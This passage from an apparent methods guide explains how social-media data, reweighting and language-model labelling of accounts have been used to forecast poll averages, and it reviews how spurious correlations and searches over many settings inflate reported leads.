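The smoothed support share is a backward moving average over w days. The usable lead, t_d, is the number of days between the last tweets in that average and the poll figure it predicts. The slope, A, is how many points the polls move for each point the smoothed share moves, and the intercept, b, adjusts the level to match the polls.

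An analyst on 9 September 2016 wants to forecast the poll average for 16 September. With a 9-day window and a usable lead of 7 days, the analyst averages Clinton's support share from 1 to 9 September. If that average is 58%, A is 0.185 and b is 41.5 points, the forecast is 0.185 × 58 + 41.5 = 52.2%, a lead over Trump of about 4.5 points.

The tweets in that window are older than the usable lead suggests. The window's middle day is 5 September, four days before the last tweets and 11 days before the date of the forecast. Those 11 days are the full lead, T_d, and the general rule is:

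T_d = t_d + (w − 1)/2

The last term is the smoothing delay, and a forecaster can only use what is left of the full lead after subtracting it.

### Fitting the formula to 2016

Least squares chooses the values that give the smallest sum of squared errors. For one trial value of t_d, a researcher pairs each day's poll figure with the smoothed online figure from t_d days earlier and fits a straight line with slope A and intercept b through the pairs. The researcher repeats this for other values of t_d and keeps the one with the smallest error. Only Clinton's series needs fitting, because Trump's mirrors it.

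With a 13-day window and the whole campaign, Bovet and colleagues got A = 0.185, b = 0.415 (41.5 points) and a full lead of 10 days. The correlation with the Times average was 0.93 and the RMSE was 0.31 points. (Elsewhere in the study they give the correlation as 0.94.)

A slope of 0.185 means that a 10-point change in Clinton's share of support on Twitter corresponded to a 1.85-point change in her poll share, or a 3.7-point change in her lead. The formula could only predict poll shares between 41.5%, if no Twitter user supported Clinton, and 60%, if all of them did.

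The slope is small probably because events changed how many of Clinton's supporters were tweeting much more than they changed voters' preferences. Classifier errors, by contrast, raise the slope, since they shrink swings in the online series. A low slope makes the forecast less sensitive to mistakes in that series. For example, without refitting, dropping a tenth of the hashtags changes the online series by 2.7 points and the forecast by 0.5 points, which is still more than the fit's error.

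The RMSE of 0.31 is small partly because the polls barely moved. In a least-squares fit, the RMSE equals the standard deviation of the target times √(1 − r²), so the RMSE and r imply that the poll average typically strayed only about 0.84 points from its mean. A flat line at the mean would have had an RMSE of that size, and the Twitter fit cut it by a little under two thirds.

That is an in-sample result, because the researchers chose A, b and t_d using the same poll figures they measured the fit against. The formula also takes the level of Clinton's support from the polls, through b, and uses Twitter only for changes in that level.

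### What smoothing costs

Bovet and colleagues found that longer windows fitted better, with the best result at 21 days. They also report that the full lead did not depend on the length of the window. If both statements hold, the usable lead follows by subtraction:

| Window (w) | Smoothing delay | Full lead (T_d) | Usable lead (t_d) | Fit to the polls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 10 days | 10 days | 0 days | r = 0.96, RMSE 0.23 |
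| 13 days | 6 days | 10 days | 4 days | r = 0.93, RMSE 0.31 |
| 9 days | 4 days | 11 days | 7 days | Fitted to June–August only |

With the 21-day window, the Twitter series matches the polls most closely but can't forecast them, because it needs tweets up to the day of the poll figure. The 13-day window allows a forecast four days ahead. To forecast a week ahead, the researchers used a 9-day window, which lets more daily noise through.

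The one-week forecast also relies on the full lead being 11 days, the value the team found by fitting the formula to data up to 1 September. With a full lead of 10 days, the 9-day window would allow only a six-day forecast. This isn't a serious problem, since a lead can't be measured to the exact day in a series as smooth as a poll average. In the worked example, where the average catches up with a 3-point jump, it rose by about 0.2 points a day, so a forecast that was off by one day would have missed by about 0.2 points during the climb and by nothing afterwards.

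The 21-day result may also explain where the lead comes from. The poll average on a given day looked most like the mean of the Twitter share over the three weeks ending that day, as it would if the Times average were roughly a three-week average of opinion and Twitter users changed their minds at the same time as everyone else. On that reading, the average for 16 September reflects opinion from 27 August to 16 September. The analyst's tweets, from 1 to 9 September, fall in the middle of this period. The forecast works because most of the period has passed by 9 September, but it misses the last seven days, so a big event on 12 September would make it less accurate.

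### Finding a lead by sliding one series along the other

The search for t_d amounts to sliding one curve along the other until they match. In this invented example, a candidate's online share rises and falls once, and the polls follow:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online share | 50 | 50 | 54 | 60 | 58 | 52 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
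| Poll share | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 53.0 | 52.6 | 51.4 | 51.0 |

The online series leads the polls by three days. Its correlation with the polls is −0.39 on the same day, −0.10 when each online figure is compared with the poll figure one day later, 0.57 at two days, 1.00 at three days and 0.45 at four days. The same-day correlation alone would make the online series look useless. The fitted line has a slope of 0.2 and an intercept of 41. Statisticians call the list of correlations at different shifts a cross-correlation.

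The answer is this clear because the example contains a turning point. If both series had risen in a straight line for ten days, every shift would have given a correlation of 1, and only the intercept would have changed. Most of the information about a lead therefore comes from turning points, and a calm campaign has few of them.

O'Connor and colleagues applied the method to the sentiment ratio of tweets containing "jobs". They compared it with two surveys of how Americans felt about the economy, Gallup's daily index and the University of Michigan's monthly Index of Consumer Sentiment. They plotted the correlation for shifts of up to 90 days in each direction, dating each survey by its last day of interviews, the earliest day anyone could have used it.

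For Gallup, the highest correlation was 0.72 with a 7-day window, 0.76 with 15 days and 0.79 with 30 days. With each of the two shorter windows, the correlation peaked at two different shifts, depending on which humps in the tweet and Gallup curves lined up. The 30-day window smoothed the humps away and left one peak. This makes the lead look better defined, but the smoothing also removed details that could have shown which alignment was right.

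The correlation fell off more slowly when tweets came before the poll than when they came after it, which the researchers took as a sign that text is a leading indicator. With a 30-day window, the highest correlation between tweets and the Michigan index was 0.64, with tweets leading by 50 days. Gallup's index predicted Michigan's better, with a correlation of 0.86 at a 20-day lead.

### The published leads side by side

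In *Public Opinion Polling with Twitter* (2016), Cody, Reagan and colleagues reported a still longer lead. They scored tweets containing "Obama" by the average happiness of the other words in them and compared the scores with Gallup's quarterly figures for Obama's job approval. The scores had a correlation of 0.56 with approval in the same quarter and 0.76 with approval a quarter later. They state in the abstract that Twitter sentiment predicts Obama's approval three months in advance.

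The studies measured their leads of 10 days, 50 days and three months differently, so the figures can't be compared directly. The 10-day figure is a full lead, counted from the middle of the window. The 50-day figure is a usable lead, counted from the end of a 30-day window, so the full lead is 50 + 14.5 = 64.5 days.

The polling delay alone can also produce a lead. The Michigan index covers about a month of interviews, so if its date is the last day of the month, the typical interview is about 15 days old, and the delay would produce a lead of about that length. A quarterly approval figure compared with a quarterly average of tweets has no such delay, because both cover the same days.

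| Study | Reported lead | Full lead | Full lead from polling delay alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovet and colleagues, Times poll average | 10 days | 10 days | About 10 days |
| O’Connor and colleagues, Michigan index | 50 days | 64.5 days | About 15 days |
| Cody and colleagues, quarterly approval | One quarter | About 91 days | About 0 days |

The 10 days in the last column is a rough figure from the earlier example of a 14-poll average. Even so, of the three leads, the delay in the polls could explain only the one in 2016. The other two could be real only if Twitter users changed their minds weeks or months before the people who answer surveys.

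The three-month figure is also weak because it comes from quarterly data, in which the shortest lead a researcher can find is three months. A true lead of two weeks would still show up as three months. The same study found that a 30-day shift improved the match with daily approval figures. Obama's approval and the happiness of tweets about him both drifted downwards over the period, and when two series share a trend, many shifts fit about equally well.

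### Why smooth series match by chance

O'Connor and colleagues argued that if tweets and polls moved at random relative to each other, the correlation would stay close to zero at every shift, so the peaks strongly suggested a real connection. This argument holds for series whose daily values are independent of one another, but not for series that wander.

A random walk, the standard example of a wandering series, is one in which each value is the previous value plus a random step. A poll average behaves a little like this, since today's figure is usually close to yesterday's. Zhu and Xie (2026), in *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks*, summarise a century of work on correlations between unrelated random walks. The statistician Udny Yule showed in 1926 that these correlations are often large. Later work put their standard deviation at about 0.49, so a correlation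 of 0.5 between two such walks is an ordinary result.

Collecting more data does not make unrelated random walks look less correlated. Zhu and Xie simulated 2,000 pairs of unrelated walks at each of several lengths and computed the distance correlation of each pair, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and also picks up curved relationships. At 5,000 steps the average was 0.50, about the same as at 50 steps, and 82% of the pairs scored above 0.3. When they compared the individual steps instead of the accumulated values, the average fell from 0.24 at 50 steps to 0.025 at 5,000.

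It also doesn't help to shuffle the days of one series many times and count how often a shuffled version matches as well as the real one, which is a common safeguard. Shuffling breaks up the long rises and falls that caused the match, so the shuffled versions almost never match as well. Zhu and Xie prove that for long enough random walks, this test will nearly always indicate a connection that does not exist.

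Support for a candidate does not drift without limit, so the random walk is a harsh comparison. *Exact and asymptotic distribution theory for the empirical correlation* (2023) also discusses series that keep returning to a fixed level. As two independent series of this kind get longer, the distribution of their correlation approaches a normal distribution centred on zero. A five-month campaign may be too short for this approximation to hold if opinion takes weeks to return to its usual level.

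Smoothing adds to the problem even when the series don't wander. Neighbouring values of a 13-day average share 12 of their 13 days, so 160 days of smoothed data hold only about as much information as 18 independent days. The table shows the standard deviation of the correlation over 160 days between two unrelated series of pure daily noise, both smoothed, calculated with a standard large-sample approximation.

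| Smoothing | Typical size of a chance correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.08 |
| 13 days | 0.23 |
| 21 days | 0.30 |
| 30 days | 0.35 |

By this measure, the correlation of 0.93 in 2016 is far too large to come from smoothing alone. Wandering in the series could produce a higher correlation than smoothing does, but the simpler measures that Bovet and colleagues built from the same tweets matched the polls poorly after the same fitting, so the formula is apparently not flexible enough to make every Twitter series fit. The correlation of 0.64 for the Michigan index is much less impressive, because it used a 30-day window and covered two years in which consumer confidence had one long decline and one recovery.

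### How searching over many settings inflates the match

Trying many shifts and smoothing windows and reporting only the best result makes a high correlation more likely to arise by chance. Ferg, Conrad and Gagnon-Bartsch (2021) measured this effect in *A Critical Evaluation of Tracking Public Opinion with Social Media*. They compared the sentiment of tweets containing "Trump" with the aggregator 538's average of his approval rating, from his inauguration in January 2017 to August 2019. The best correlation among 2,745 combinations of 45 smoothing windows and 61 shifts was 0.52.

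They then repeated the whole search for 497 words and symbols that appeared in ordinary tweets every day and should have no connection with Trump's approval. Of these placebos, 23 (4.6%) beat the "Trump" tweets, including "enough", "room" and "17". The placebo words often appeared in fewer tweets a day, so their scores were noisier, which should have made them easier to beat. The researchers concluded that any signal was very weak.

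The best settings were suspicious too. For the "Trump" tweets, the best window was 45 days and the best shift was 30 days, both the largest allowed. The shift was also in the wrong direction, with tweets following the polls by a month. Many of the placebo words did best at the longest window too. When a search ends at the edge of its range, the correlation has probably been rising with the amount of smoothing, and a wider range would have given a different "best" lead.

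The 50-day lead also depended on the range searched. In *Social Media as an Alternative to Surveys of Opinions About the Economy*, Conrad, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues (2021) reproduced the result almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.65, using a different collection of "jobs" tweets from 2008 and 2009. When they extended the search to windows and leads of up to 100 days, the correlation was highest near the corner of the range, with tweets about 100 days ahead. They could not explain such a long lead and would have expected a difference of only days.

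The team's other tests weakened the finding more. The original study divided the number of positive tweets by the number of negative ones. When the team instead subtracted the negative from the positive and divided by all tweets, the correlation dropped from 0.65 to 0.00. Job advertisements correlated with consumer confidence at 0.71, but tweets about news and politics at only 0.17. The correlation for all the tweets also varied by year: 0.21 in 2008, 0.66 in 2009, −0.03 in 2010, 0.54 in 2011 and 0.02 in 2012. The team, some of whom had earlier published work extending the original finding, concluded that the relationship had probably been spurious from the start.

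### Checking a lead before trusting it

One check is to compare changes instead of levels, which is called differencing. Two series that both drift upwards for unrelated reasons have a high correlation, but there is no reason for their week-to-week changes to agree. Conrad and colleagues used a simple version, counting how often two series move in the same direction. The "jobs" tweets and the Michigan survey did so 47% of the time from day to day and 52% from week to week, about what chance would give.

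The month-to-month agreement was 70%, 61% or 65%, depending on whether the researchers started their months on the 1st, 2nd or 4th. There were only 23 monthly changes, so 70% is 16 matches, and coin flips would produce at least that many about one time in 21.

Differencing can also hide a real relationship, because it removes the slow movements and keeps the noise. Michigan interviews about 500 people a month, or 17 a day, so the direction of its daily changes is almost entirely random, and even a perfect measure of consumer confidence would predict it correctly only near 50% of the time. The weekly result is better evidence, but it still uses little more than a hundred interviews a week. A poll average is better for this test because it combines many more interviews. Weekly changes in the average are a sensible choice because daily changes are tiny. *Predicting Changes In Public Opinion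 With Twitter*, a dissertation on Twitter sentiment and daily polls, finds that shifts in sentiment towards the president predict shifts in his approval 14 days later.

A second check is to set the lead before looking at the data used to judge the forecast. Researchers can work out the expected lead from the time taken by the polls' fieldwork, publication and averaging, and treat anything much longer as a warning. Or they can estimate the lead on one part of a campaign and keep it for the rest. Bovet and colleagues fitted A, b and the lead to the data up to 1 September and changed nothing afterwards, and their series kept tracking the polls until election day. This is much stronger evidence than the in-sample correlation of 0.93, because the lead could no longer adapt to the later polls.

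The third check replaces the poll average with single polls, each dated by the middle of its fieldwork. In the earlier example of a jump from 50% to 53%, a poll conducted on days 0 to 2 would show 53% at once, so a Twitter series that rose on day 0 would have no lead over single polls. If a ten-day lead over the average disappears, tweets were only quicker to collect and publish. If a lead of two or three days remains, opinion probably moved on Twitter first.

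Comparing the series with single polls is hard because single polls are noisy. In a poll of 1,000 people with 16% undecided or backing third parties, the two-candidate share rests on 840 answers and has a standard error of 1.7 points, about twice the typical movement of the 2016 average. A researcher would need many polls and would first have to subtract each firm's house effect. The Times average drew on 270 polls, which might have been enough. Bovet and colleagues compared their series only with the average, so their results don't separate the part of the ten-day lag caused by slow polls from the part caused by opinion spreading later among people who weren't on Twitter.

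## Training on past polls, or treating users as survey respondents

Bovet and colleagues used hashtags to decide which candidate a tweet favoured, then used the polls only to fit a slope, an intercept and a time lead. Some researchers instead run a regression in which past poll figures determine how much each word counts, without sorting tweets by candidate. Others treat Twitter accounts as respondents in a survey with an unrepresentative sample. They estimate each account holder's age, income and vote, then reweight the accounts to resemble the electorate.

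### Weights on words and weights on users

A regression can predict a party's poll figure from how often each word appears on Twitter each day by giving every word a weight, as the 2016 classifier did. With 80,000 words and 200 polls, countless sets of weights fit the past polls perfectly, but nearly all of them would predict the next poll badly. Prediction is also harder because most Twitter users rarely write about politics.

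Lampos, Preoţiuc-Pietro and Cohn (2013), in *A user-centric model of voting intention from Social Media*, tackled both problems by giving weights to users as well as words:

poll figure = β + the sum of (user weight × word weight × frequency)

The sum covers every user-word pair. Frequency is the share of the user's tweets that day that contain the word, and β is a constant. The model is called bilinear because fixing either set of weights makes it an ordinary linear regression.

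In an invented model of Labour's share with two users, two words and a β of 38, the word "budget" has a weight of −4 and "strike" a weight of 6. A journalist with a user weight of 2 writes "budget" in half of their tweets that day and "strike" in a tenth, which contributes 2 × (0.5 × −4 + 0.1 × 6) = −2.8. A student with a user weight of 0.5 writes "strike" in 40% of their tweets and never "budget", which contributes 0.5 × 0.4 × 6 = 1.2. The estimate for Labour is 38 − 2.8 + 1.2 = 36.4%.

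The British data had 42,000 users and 81,000 words. A separate weight for every user-word pair would require 3.4 billion weights, while the bilinear model needs about 123,000. That is still far more than the number of polls, so the researchers added a regularisation penalty, which discourages large weights and sets most weights to zero. They fitted the word weights with the user weights fixed, then the user weights with the word weights fixed, and repeated the cycle once. More rounds eventually made the model less accurate on polls that were not used to fit it.

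The most accurate version of the model fits all the parties together. It keeps or drops each word for every party at once, but can give a word a positive weight for one party and a negative weight for another. This suits politics, where good news for one party is often bad news for its rivals.

### How the bilinear model scored

For Britain, Lampos and colleagues used 60 million tweets from April 2010 to February 2012 and 240 polls by the firm YouGov. They chose users from each region in proportion to its population. For Austria, political experts picked 1,100 accounts, which sent 800,000 tweets during 2012. Only 65 Austrian polls were available, so the researchers raised the total to 98 by copying polls to the day before where they could.

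They fitted the model to the earlier polls, predicted the next five, added those five to the training data, and repeated this until they had predicted 50 polls. The table gives the RMSE in points, averaged over three British or four Austrian parties.

| Method | UK | Austria |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all training polls | 1.69 | 1.85 |
| Last poll | 1.72 | 1.47 |
| Regression on words only | 3.07 | 1.44 |
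| Bilinear, each party separately | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| Bilinear, all parties together | 1.48 | 1.44 |

Lampos and colleagues label the row for regression on words "Linear" on their poster for the same work, but the study did not test linear extrapolation of past polls. The figure of 3.07 shows only that a regression on British tweets without user weights did much worse than repeating the last poll.

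In Austria, the best bilinear model beat the last poll by 0.03 points. This is effectively a tie, since about a third of the polls were copies and the last poll predicted better for two of the four parties. The word regression did about as well as the best bilinear model, probably because the experts had already removed the irrelevant users.

The British gain of 0.25 points is larger, but the last poll is a weak baseline when single polls are noisy. Even the mean of all past polls, some more than a year old, beat it. If opinion had not changed and all of the last poll's error had been sampling noise, the mean of the last five polls would have had an RMSE of about 1.34, lower than the model's 1.48. Opinion did change, so that RMSE would be higher, but it is unclear from the study whether Twitter would have beaten a short average of recent polls. The researchers noted that adding the last poll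 to the model would probably improve it.

These errors can't be compared with the 0.31 points that Bovet and colleagues reported, because they were predicting a smooth poll average. A poll of 1,000 people has a standard error of about 1.5 points for a party on 40%, so even a perfect measure of opinion would miss single polls of that size by roughly as much as this model did.

The model can produce a figure for every day, but it doesn't run ahead of the polls, because the researchers matched each day's tweets with the same day's poll. Training on an average this way could also build in the average's delay. In the earlier example, support jumps on day 0 and the average takes 17 days to catch up. The model would give little weight to words that people use only in the first two days, when the average has barely moved, and more to words still in use two weeks later. A forecaster would have to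 pair each day's tweets with the poll figure from several days later.

A model trained on past polls can also give weight to words and users for no good reason. In the model built by Lampos and colleagues, an art fanzine's announcement of a website about Liverpool was among the tweets that counted most in Labour's favour. They suggest that art and political opinion may have a hidden connection, but the weight could equally reflect a coincidence that would not recur in the next campaign.

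### Learning from state polls

More polls make such coincidences less likely, and a US presidential campaign produces many more state polls than national turning points. *Predicting and Interpolating State‐Level Polls Using Twitter Textual Data* (Beauchamp, 2017) combined 1,200 state polls from the 2012 campaign with over 100 million political tweets that could be placed in a state. Beauchamp also used a regularised linear regression, which selects the words that best explain the polls, but he did not weight individual users.

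His aim was partly to fill gaps in state polling. O'Connell (2016) explains in *Want the most telling presidential polling data?* that state polls are rare and mostly cover swing states. A model that has learned which words go with Democratic support in Ohio and Florida can give an estimate for a state that nobody has polled.

To be useful for forecasting, a model has to track changes within a state, which is harder than matching differences between states. Massachusetts is more Democratic than Utah in every poll, and people in the two states write about different things, so a model could match many state polls just by recognising where the tweets came from.

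In the abstract of a workshop talk, *Predicting, Extrapolating and Interpolating State-level Polls using Twitter*, Beauchamp (2014) claimed that his model predicted short-term changes in the polls more accurately than past polls alone could. He tested it with a rolling window, fitting the model to past data, predicting later polls, and then moving the window forward.

In the abstract of the published article, Beauchamp writes more cautiously that the Twitter measures track polls and "to some degree predict" them, and he no longer mentions beating past polls. This doesn't prove that the advantage disappeared, since abstracts get shorter in revision. But neither abstract includes an error figure, so the earlier claim should not count as evidence of a large gain.

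Beauchamp's approach comes closest of those in this section to what a forecaster needs, because it gives a daily series for each state and he tested it on polls that came after its training data. But he predicted individual state polls, so a forecaster would still have to find out how far in advance the series predicts a polling average.

### Reweighting an unrepresentative sample

Survey researchers have a standard way of correcting samples that contain too many people of one kind, and it works on Twitter users too. Suppose 40% of voters in a country have a degree and 60% do not. A researcher finds 1,000 users whose education and vote are known:

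| Group | Users in sample | Support for candidate A | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 700 | 60% | 40% |
| No degree | 300 | 45% | 60% |

The share of users who support A is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 45 = 55.5%. Poststratification instead weights the groups by their true shares of the electorate, which gives 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 45 = 51%.

Researchers usually need more than two groups. Dividing voters by state, age, sex, ethnicity, education, income and past vote creates over 100,000 cells, most with no users in the sample. Multilevel regression estimates support in those cells using data from similar ones. Suppose the sample has only four users without degrees in Wyoming, and three of them support A. That is 75%, but four people are weak evidence, and the national figure for people without degrees is 45%.

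The regression gives an estimate in between. A simple version gives the cell's own data a weight of n/(n + 36), where n is the number of users in it. The 36 is suitable when states typically differ from the national figure by about 8 points. With four users, the weight is 0.1 and the estimate is 0.1 × 75 + 0.9 × 45 = 48%. With 360 users, the estimate would be 72%. Statisticians call the whole procedure multilevel regression and poststratification, or MRP.

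MRP corrects only for the characteristics the researcher includes. If 66% of graduates on Twitter support A but only 60% of other graduates do, the estimate will be too high by 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 points, however many graduates are in the sample.

Including past vote in the weighting could remove one of the main problems with the 2016 series, which moved largely because Clinton's supporters stopped posting and later resumed. In a hypothetical electorate, half voted for party A last time and half for party B, and 95% of A's past voters and 5% of B's now support A. If 50 past voters of each party post, A has 50%. If 20 of A's past voters then stop posting, A's raw share drops to 39%, but its reweighted share stays at 50% because each group of past voters still counts as half the electorate.

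This correction doesn't always help forecasting. Polls can also move because one side's supporters stop answering, and if pollsters don't weight by past vote, that movement will show up in the average. A reweighted Twitter series would then measure opinion better but predict the polls less accurately.

### Using a language model to fill in the questionnaire

Twitter profiles rarely state a person's income or past vote, so researchers using MRP have to estimate them. Cerina and Duch (2020), in *Converting the Twitter API into an Online Panel*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to do this. Cerina and Duch (2025), in *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling*, used a language model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *Royal Society Open Science* published the 2025 paper in March 2026.

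Researchers collected Twitter accounts that had mentioned Trump or Biden before the 2020 election. For 4,459 of them, a model used the profile and the latest ten tweets to choose from lists of categories for sex, age, ethnicity, education, household income, 2016 vote and 2020 vote. It identified the account holder's state in a separate step.

The researchers checked the model's answers against those of Mechanical Turk workers who had seen much the same information. On 2020 votes, the model and the workers agreed on 81% of 3,537 accounts. When both assigned an account to either Trump or Biden, they chose different candidates only 3% of the time. They disagreed mostly about who would vote at all. Of the 354 people whom the workers expected not to vote, the model classified 71 as nonvoters.

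The demographic answers were worse. In a sample of 1,000, the model would have put about 590 more people in the bracket above $100,000 than the workers did. These errors matter in MRP because a person placed in the wrong cell gets the wrong weight.

Cerina and Duch then corrected for the platform itself, which may attract one side's supporters even after adjustment for demographics. If 65% of the sampled accounts support a candidate whose true support is 50%, the odds in the sample are 65 to 35 instead of 50 to 50, or 1.86 times too high. The correction divides the odds in every group by 1.86, so a group with 70% support in the sample falls to 56%.

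This correction requires already knowing the candidate's true support. Cerina and Duch took it from FiveThirtyEight's national poll average, using a single mean for the whole campaign. The polls therefore set the national level, much like the intercept in Bovet and colleagues' formula, while the accounts supply the differences between states and the movement over time.

The table shows how far, in points, the estimates of Trump's margin over Biden were from the result in each state. A negative average error means the estimates understated Trump's margin on average.

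| Source of the estimates | RMSE | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, ten tweets per account | 6 | −5 |
| Language model, five tweets per account | 10 | −9 |
| Workers' labels of the same kind of accounts | 11 | −9 |
| Workers' own voting intentions | 9 | 0 |
| American National Election Studies, an academic survey | 3 | 0 |
| FiveThirtyEight's forecast | 5 | −4 |
| 2016 results plus the true national swing | 3 | 1 |

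All but the last two rows use the same corrected version of MRP. With ten tweets per account, the language model did nearly as well as FiveThirtyEight, for about one cent per person. The last row is a benchmark that adds the national swing to the 2016 results. Nobody knows that swing until after the election, but the benchmark beat the Twitter estimates by a wide margin, so most of what they got right was already in the 2016 vote.

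The five-tweet version covered 30,154 accounts, seven times as many, and did considerably worse. Cerina and Duch blame poor labels from too little text.

GPT-3.5's training data ran to September 2021, so it included the election result. Cerina and Duch argue that because the model labelled accounts one at a time, it was unlikely to have adjusted its answers to add up to the right total, though they admit that this is not impossible.

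### A daily trend from reweighted accounts

Cerina and Duch's model also includes an effect for each day, so it produces a national series for the last 30 days of the campaign. With ten tweets per account, the correlation with FiveThirtyEight's daily average was 0.83 for the Democratic share but only 0.2 for the Republican share. The voting intentions of the Mechanical Turk workers had a correlation of 0.71 with the average for the Republican share and no clear relationship with it for the Democratic share.

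These correlations are weak evidence that the series tracks opinion. By the approximation used earlier for chance correlations, two unrelated series as smooth as a 13-day average would typically have a correlation of around 0.5 over 30 days. Support for one major candidate largely mirrors support for the other, so a method that followed the race should do well on both. Cerina and Duch compared the series only with the same day's average, so their results don't show whether it leads the average.

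The choice of labels could change the direction of the trend. Trump lost ground to Biden over the month in both the five-tweet version and the one based on workers' labels, but not in the ten-tweet version. A forecaster in October 2020 would have had three series from the same platform and no sure way to tell which to trust.

### Polling X accounts during the 2024 campaign

A live test avoids using a model that was trained on the result. Cerina (2025) used *PoSSUM*, a protocol for surveying social media users, to conduct five live polls during the 2024 US campaign. The polls ran on a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o whose training had ended in October 2023.

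Cerina searched X for posts about the candidates, and also for posts on trending topics because people who write about politics are unusually engaged. The language model discarded organisations, bots and people outside the United States. Each remaining account counted towards a quota, such as white women aged 45 to 54 in a certain income bracket who had voted for Biden, and Cerina skipped accounts whose quota was full. The model read about 20 recent posts from each political account and about 40 from each of the others, and chose the user's most likely vote. MRP adjusted the sample to census data and the 2020 vote. Unlike the 2020 study, this one didn't use current polls to set the overall level of support.

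The last poll, from 17 to 26 October, had about 1,050 accounts. It picked the winner in 50 of 51 contests, missing only Nevada. Repeating the 2020 winners would have got 45 right, since Trump gained six states in 2024. PoSSUM therefore did well to identify five of those six, but getting the other 45 right is only weak evidence of its accuracy.

PoSSUM's estimates of the state margins had an RMSE of 7.3 points overall and about 3 in the seven swing states. They were on average 2.6 points too low for Trump, and the 90% intervals contained only 61% of the results. Nationally, PoSSUM estimated a shift of 2.5 points towards Trump since 2020, and YouGov estimated 1.9. The true shift was 5.9.

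Cerina also compared PoSSUM with other polling firms in the states each firm had polled. PoSSUM's RMSE was 1.1 points lower than YouGov's and 0.5 lower than The New York Times and Siena College's, but 1.4 higher than Emerson's and 2.2 higher than AtlasIntel's. It did about as well as an average pollster, which is impressive for a survey that interviewed no one, but the average of many pollsters' results is harder to match than one pollster's.

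PoSSUM's five polls are too few to form a daily series. Cerina estimated a probability of 0.18 that PoSSUM's national figures moved in step with the poll average, compared with 0.38 for YouGov's, and called the test inconclusive. With only five polls of about 1,000 accounts each, even a method that tracked opinion perfectly could have failed the test.

A daily version would be affordable. At X's 2026 price of half a cent per post, reading 30 posts from each of 1,000 accounts costs $150, not counting the cost of finding the accounts. A month of daily runs would use 900,000 posts, well under the pay-per-use cap of 3 million. Noise is a bigger problem, as it is with single polls. Averaging nine days would reduce the standard error from at least 1.6 points to about 0.5, but would shorten the lead by four days.

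The language model may also react slowly. Someone who posts three times a week takes almost seven weeks to write 20 posts, so older posts could hide a change of mind for some time. PoSSUM also overestimated Robert F. Kennedy Jr. by 3.6 points and Cornel West by 3. Cerina suggests, as one possible explanation, that the language model relied on polls in its training data, from a time when third-party candidates were doing better. If so, its estimates would lean towards the opinion of a year earlier and lag the polls rather than lead them. Reading the same accounts every day would reduce the noise but not this lag.

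### Polls as an ingredient, and asking a language model directly

Some models use tweets and polls together to predict the election result. In *THANOS*, Ghosh, Boettcher and colleagues (2025) built one model that combines polls with the frequency of hashtags on Twitter, and another that adds network centrality, a measure of how well connected an account is. They applied both to Ireland's 2018 referendum on its 36th constitutional amendment and to the 2018 US Senate elections. They report that hashtags were enough in races with a clear favourite, while the network measures helped in close ones.

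These models estimate the level of support on election day. To predict next week's poll average, a forecaster would have to rebuild them with that average as the target. Because the polls are already an input, the forecaster would also have to show that adding tweets improves on the polls alone.

Researchers can also skip social media and ask a language model what the public thinks. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) uses a public dataset of answers that several models gave almost every day during the 2024 campaign, and compares them with five published polls. The prompt asked each model to predict the percentage of voters who would say in an exit poll that they viewed a candidate favourably or unfavourably.

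All nine model set-ups overestimated Kamala Harris's favourability. The median estimate was about 60%, roughly 10 to 15 points above the polls, and GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo put it above 80%. Errors for Trump were smaller, typically 5 to 10 points, and were overestimates or underestimates depending on the poll. Neither web search nor averaging the answers over seven days consistently helped.

The models gave answers daily, but many repeated the same figure for days at a time, and GPT-4o never changed its figure for Trump. The prompt partly explains this, because it was about an exit poll in November, and a model that predicted no change would give the same answer each day.

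The models date from 2024 and the researchers used plain prompts, so a current model with a better prompt might come much closer to the polls. That would not necessarily help a forecaster, because a model with web search can repeat the published average, which is accurate but gives no advance notice of changes. To predict next week's average, the model would need information that the polls don't yet reflect, and voters' posts are one place to find it.

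## Forecasting a poll average from past polls alone

A poll average's past values are a strong baseline for judging any online series, because aggregators smooth their figures and next week's value is usually close to today's. But poll-only methods differ greatly in quality, and comparing an online series with a poor poll-only method can make the series look better than it is.

### Five forecasts from the same seven days

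Suppose a candidate's two-candidate share in a poll average rises a little over a week:

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poll average | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.1 | 52.3 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 52.7 |

The crudest way to forecast the day-14 value on day 7 is to take the mean of the past values, which is 366.1/7 = 52.3. Bovet and colleagues tested this method in 2016, using the mean of the Times average over a training period from June to August. The mean ignores the order of the values, so a candidate who had fallen from 52.7 to 52.0 through the same values would get the same forecast.

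The no-change forecast is the latest value, 52.7.

Linear extrapolation fits a straight line by least squares and extends it:

forecast = mean + slope × (target day − middle day)

slope = sum of [(day − middle day) × (value − mean)] ÷ sum of (day − middle day)²

The middle day is day 4. Dividing the top sum, 3.6, by the bottom sum, 28, gives a slope of 0.129 points a day. Day 14 is ten days later, so the forecast is 52.3 + 10 × 0.129 = 53.6. Bovet and colleagues fitted their line to the last three weeks of the average, as Beauchamp had done with state polls.

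A damped trend also follows the slope but assumes that it will fade:

forecast h days ahead = level + slope × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

The damping factor φ is between 0 and 1, and a value of 1 would give the straight line again. With φ = 0.8, a week of trend adds only 3.2 days' worth of slope, and no horizon adds more than four. If the analyst takes the level on day 7 and the slope from the fitted line, the forecast is 52.69 + 0.129 × 3.16 = 53.1. Hyndman, in *Forecasting in R*, gives the full method, which updates both quantities every day:

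level = α × today's value + (1 − α) × (yesterday's level + φ × yesterday's slope)

slope = β × (today's level − yesterday's level) + (1 − β) × φ × yesterday's slope

Here α and β, also between 0 and 1, set how quickly the level and slope respond to new data. *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (Gardner and McKenzie, 1985) introduced the damped trend in response to evidence that forecasts improved when forecasters damped or ignored trends unlikely to last.

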